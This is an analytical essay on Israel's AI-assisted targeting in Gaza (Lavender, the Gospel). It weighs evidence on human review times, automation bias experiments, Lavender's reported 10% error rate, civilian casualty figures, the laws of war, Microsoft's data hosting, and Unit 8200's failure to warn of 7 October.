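By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the unit's archive to plan air strikes in Gaza, but the article does not connect the archive to Lavender or the Gospel by name.

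Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that the company had not known about any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's later findings cast doubt on that denial. In September 2025, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that an inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's subscriptions. The inquiry could not establish what the files contained, because it examined only Microsoft's business records, not the ministry's data.

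Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), left those findings unchanged and promised stricter reviews of national security contracts. Microsoft still sells the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* adds that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

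Sariel paid little attention in the book to the possibility that a company might end its service, but the damage in this case may have been small. Lawfare cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data.

### Did engineers build the systems from the book?

There is little evidence that the systems' developers worked from the book, although the Guardian's word "blueprint" suggests that they did. +972 wrote only that Sariel advocates such a system and that the system he describes resembles Lavender. None of these reports cites an engineer who used the book or an internal document that refers to it.

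The technical resemblance is also inconclusive, because Sariel's seven steps would fit almost any machine-learning project. His targets machine and the system in Colonel Yoav's lecture both learn from known examples without cases confirmed to be harmless, but this approach is common when such cases are hard to get.

Sariel's ideas could have reached the engineers without the book. The Post says he came back from Washington full of plans, and he could have argued for them in meetings or passed around his manuscript. The book probably also drew on what he had learned from the databases and searches he was already running in 2015.

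## Did people stay in control, and did the promised benefits follow?

Sariel expected teams of people and machines to make better decisions than people alone, notice threats that analysts miss, and help an army spare civilians and win wars sooner. The war in Gaza is the largest public test of these expectations, but its results are hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and from an army defending its own conduct.

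### Twenty seconds per target

An intelligence officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant that Lavender had marked. He checked only that the target was a man, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

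The officers said army policy let them adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. The army allowed this after a check about two weeks into the war, in which intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly.

The IDF (2024) gives a very different account in a statement it last updated in October 2026. It says an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion before the intelligence officer and the commander approve it. Unlike the officers' accounts of what people did, the statement mostly sets out rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and says the issue is what happens after the machine's initial analysis.

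The Washington Post found that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to corroborate a Lavender prediction. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's article when they call the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". That goes too far, given what the soldier said. Twenty seconds was probably near the low end of a wide range of decision times, and nobody outside the army knows how many strikes were decided that quickly.

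The time per target makes an enormous difference to the human bottleneck. This is how much work Sariel's imagined 1,500 new targets a day would take:

| Time per target | Hours of work a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 |
| 3 minutes | 75 hours | about 9 |
| 30 minutes | 750 hours | about 94 |
| 5 hours | 7,500 hours | about 940 |

At 20 seconds per target, one tired person could approve the whole day's list, but only by checking almost nothing. An army can speed up the work without skipping the checks by having software gather the evidence, but it still needs people to judge that evidence.

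The Israeli army may have had enough people to vet its targets. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory round the clock early in the war. If 100 of them had vetted targets for eight hours a day, they could have spent almost two hours on each of the roughly 430 targets the army was attacking daily. At half an hour per name, they could have checked all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 23 days.

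In a remark repeated by The Conversation, one officer called human review of every target "not feasible at all". Another told +972 that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. B. recalled commanders shouting for more targets. Some of the manpower shortage therefore came from how many people the army wanted to attack and how quickly.

### Automation bias or orders?

Recent experiments suggest that soldiers are less prone to automation bias than many critics assume. This bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, is a common explanation for rubber-stamping.

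Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI system or a human analyst, then gave advice that was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

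The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44% of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust. The count covers 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, so it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

In a larger experiment, closer to conditions in Gaza, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to rely on the software. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially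 if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detail closed the gap.

The experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to computers, but it does not contradict B., who said the army had told officers to accept Lavender's output. Participants in an experiment have no commander shouting for more targets. One reader of the study noted in a comment on Schneier's blog that more vengeful participants approved more strikes, and B. described the mood after 7 October as "painful and vindictive".

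There may also have been some automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. B. said officers checked more carefully at first and relaxed once Lavender kept "getting it right". But if the officers' account is correct, the main problem was an order. Kahn and colleagues also attribute harm from such a procedure to the senior officers behind it rather than to bias in the person at the screen.

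### What a 10% error rate means

Lavender was allegedly wrong about 10% of the people it marked, which would mean its precision was 90%. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, about 3,700 of them were false positives. Sariel had written that a 70% or 80% match was good enough, so Lavender may have exceeded the book's standard and still wrongly listed thousands of people as potential targets.

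The real number could be higher. Lowering the threshold normally makes a list less precise, and nobody has said which threshold the sample tested. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser criterion than membership of its armed wing. The army could also have the right name but bomb the wrong house. B. said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

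Nobody has published an error rate for human analysts working under the same pressure, so it is unclear whether Lavender makes more mistakes than they would. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may have been right, although the Post's sources said an internal audit found one language tool less accurate than a human officer.

### The rules commanders set

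Even a perfect list would have left civilians in great danger. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, though it had previously allowed none. For some senior commanders it accepted more than 100. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five at one point, which made attacks difficult when whole families were at home, and then went up again. The army denies using such blanket allowances and says it assesses each strike individually.

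An invented example separates the effect of the software's errors from the effect of these rules. Suppose the army bombs ten marked men at home, each with ten civilians in the house, and one of the ten men is not a militant. It kills nine militants and 101 civilians. With a perfect list, it would have spared the tenth house and still killed the nine militants, along with 90 civilians. The software's mistake accounts for 11 of the civilian deaths, and the rule permits the other 90. The software also contributes to those 90 deaths, because without it the army would have had fewer names and addresses.

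Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A soldier told the Post that his unit compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the comparison suggested that 25% or less of the residents were still there, the program showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It thinks the data probably came from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm.

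RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the same technology could have saved lives if planners had used it to compare weapons and times of attack. Three officers told +972 that the army instead dropped unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were expensive. RUSI blames failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". That seems too strong, since the program cannot detect children, but people did choose to rely on it. According to +972, the army also stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants, so it gave up its best chance to learn how often it was wrong.

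### How many of the dead were civilians?

The army told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Public casualty figures cannot show whether this is true, but they make it hard to argue that civilian deaths were few.

By June 2026, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 73,000 dead, according to AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000* (2026). In January, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports that the military accepted a toll of around 70,000, but a military spokesman said the reports "do not reflect official data" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). The true toll may be higher, as research by Michael Spagat of the University of London, cited by The Independent, suggests that more than 75,000 people had died by January 2025, when the ministry had counted about 45,600.

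The ministry's death count does not separate civilians from fighters. Shortly before the ceasefire of October 2025, the army said it had killed at least 22,000 fighters. Subtracting that figure from the ministry's January 2026 count of 71,667 deaths implies that about 69% of the dead were civilians, or 2.3 for each fighter. The Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* gives a ratio of more than three to one, but that seems to be the ratio of all deaths to fighters.

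Al Jazeera's *Israel accepts Gaza's 70,000 death toll* cites a leaked military report that put the civilian share of deaths above 80%. The Israeli army disputes the UN's figures for civilian deaths, according to L'Orient Today, and in January it was reportedly still working out its own count.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. They cover ground fighting and shelling as well as air strikes, and nobody has published the number of deaths from strikes that Lavender or the Gospel suggested. +972's sources also disagree on the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

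### Is this kind of targeting lawful?

Under the laws of war, an army may attack only fighters and military objects, a rule called distinction. Another rule, proportionality, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Armies must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a time or weapon that reduces the harm. These rules apply whether or not an army uses AI.

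Human Rights Watch accepts that Lavender and the Gospel are not autonomous weapons. Its main objection concerns the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The law presumes that a person is a civilian, but Lavender marks people as suspects based on patterns that may be innocent. Human Rights Watch says that harming civilians by acting on such output without enough scrutiny would violate the laws of war and could be a war crime. It also cites warnings from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that soldiers may rely too much on these tools and that a faster pace can prevent thorough checks.

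The case for the tools is that human analysts also work from incomplete evidence, and good software could help them find more of it. Shereshevsky thinks military AI may help distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, says AI can bring more speed and precision than people achieve alone, but warns about flawed data and automation bias. Human Rights Watch quotes the ICRC as saying that armies must follow existing rules when they use new technology, which leaves room for lawful use. If analysts really followed the IDF's written procedure, the objection about distinction would be much weaker.

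Proportionality is a harder problem for the army if the officers are right about fixed allowances. Armies can use the expected number of civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. A US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State told an American magazine that an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Under the rule the Israeli officers described, 15 deaths needed no special permission, so nobody had to ask whether killing a particular junior militant justified them. RUSI also doubts that military lawyers could have examined every strike closely, given how many there were.

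Shereshevsky is more worried about lawful strikes. The law allows an army to attack military targets but does not require it to attack all of them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or reach every one. He and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that AI weakens this restraint by supplying so many targets. They propose, among other things, that an AI-assisted strike be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that such a rule could encourage fighters to hide among civilians, and that nobody yet knows whether armies without these systems would destroy much less.

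### Did more targets bring a quicker victory?

Sariel thought a constant supply of new targets would make the enemy want to stop fighting. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, OPB reported. The ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025, two years and three days after the war began. OPB's *Over 1,000 people killed during Gaza ceasefire, Palestinian authorities say* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Israel was still operating against Hamas and had expanded the territory it controlled in Gaza.

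Blaise Misztal of JINSA told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. Israel did kill thousands of fighters, and the war might have lasted even longer without AI. Hostages, tunnels and politics also affected its length. But Goodfriend wrote in January 2025 that fifteen months of AI-assisted war had achieved none of Israel's stated aims.

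The war in Gaza is strong evidence against Sariel's claim that more targets would bring a quick victory, though it does not prove that AI prolonged the war. The supply of new targets may even have removed a reason to pause. Two people told the Post that the target bank ran low early in the war and that AI refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue uninterrupted. B. thought the bombing had made Israel safer in the short term but would help Hamas recruit from bereaved families for years.

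Lebanon is a better example for Sariel's defenders. Hezbollah, the enemy he had in mind, accepted a ceasefire in November 2024, about two months after Israel's main offensive began. But Israel had also killed much of Hezbollah's leadership and blown up thousands of its pagers, so it is hard to know how much a faster supply of targets contributed to the ceasefire.

### The failure to warn of 7 October

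Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took 253 hostages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 commander resigns*. In his September 2024 resignation letter, Sariel wrote that responsibility for Unit 8200's part in the failure "rests entirely with me". He admitted he had not emphasised the danger of two Hamas commando divisions a few minutes from Israeli communities.

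An analyst had seen the danger, unlike in the book's Pittsburgh example. According to the Post, she was an experienced member of the unit who had uncovered Hamas's battle plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The two former commanders who blame the emphasis on AI said it had eroded a "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could easily take their concerns to top commanders.

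The Post's sources also described weaknesses in the technology. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Senior commanders received reports that did not show whether each finding came from an algorithm or a human source, which made it harder to judge how far to trust it.

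Sariel suggests a different explanation in his letter. In a passage that Israel Hayom quotes, he wrote that the unit had collected and shared detailed information about Hamas's plans, but that the information "failed to shatter the basic intelligence and military assumptions" of the unit or its partners. This is plausible, though he had an interest in saying it. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973, before it used machine learning, when it discounted signs of an Egyptian and Syrian attack.

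The two explanations are fairly compatible, since technology could have made the false assumptions harder to challenge without creating them. The analyst was like the study partner in Sariel's own Talmud story who raises objections, but she could not get into the discussion.
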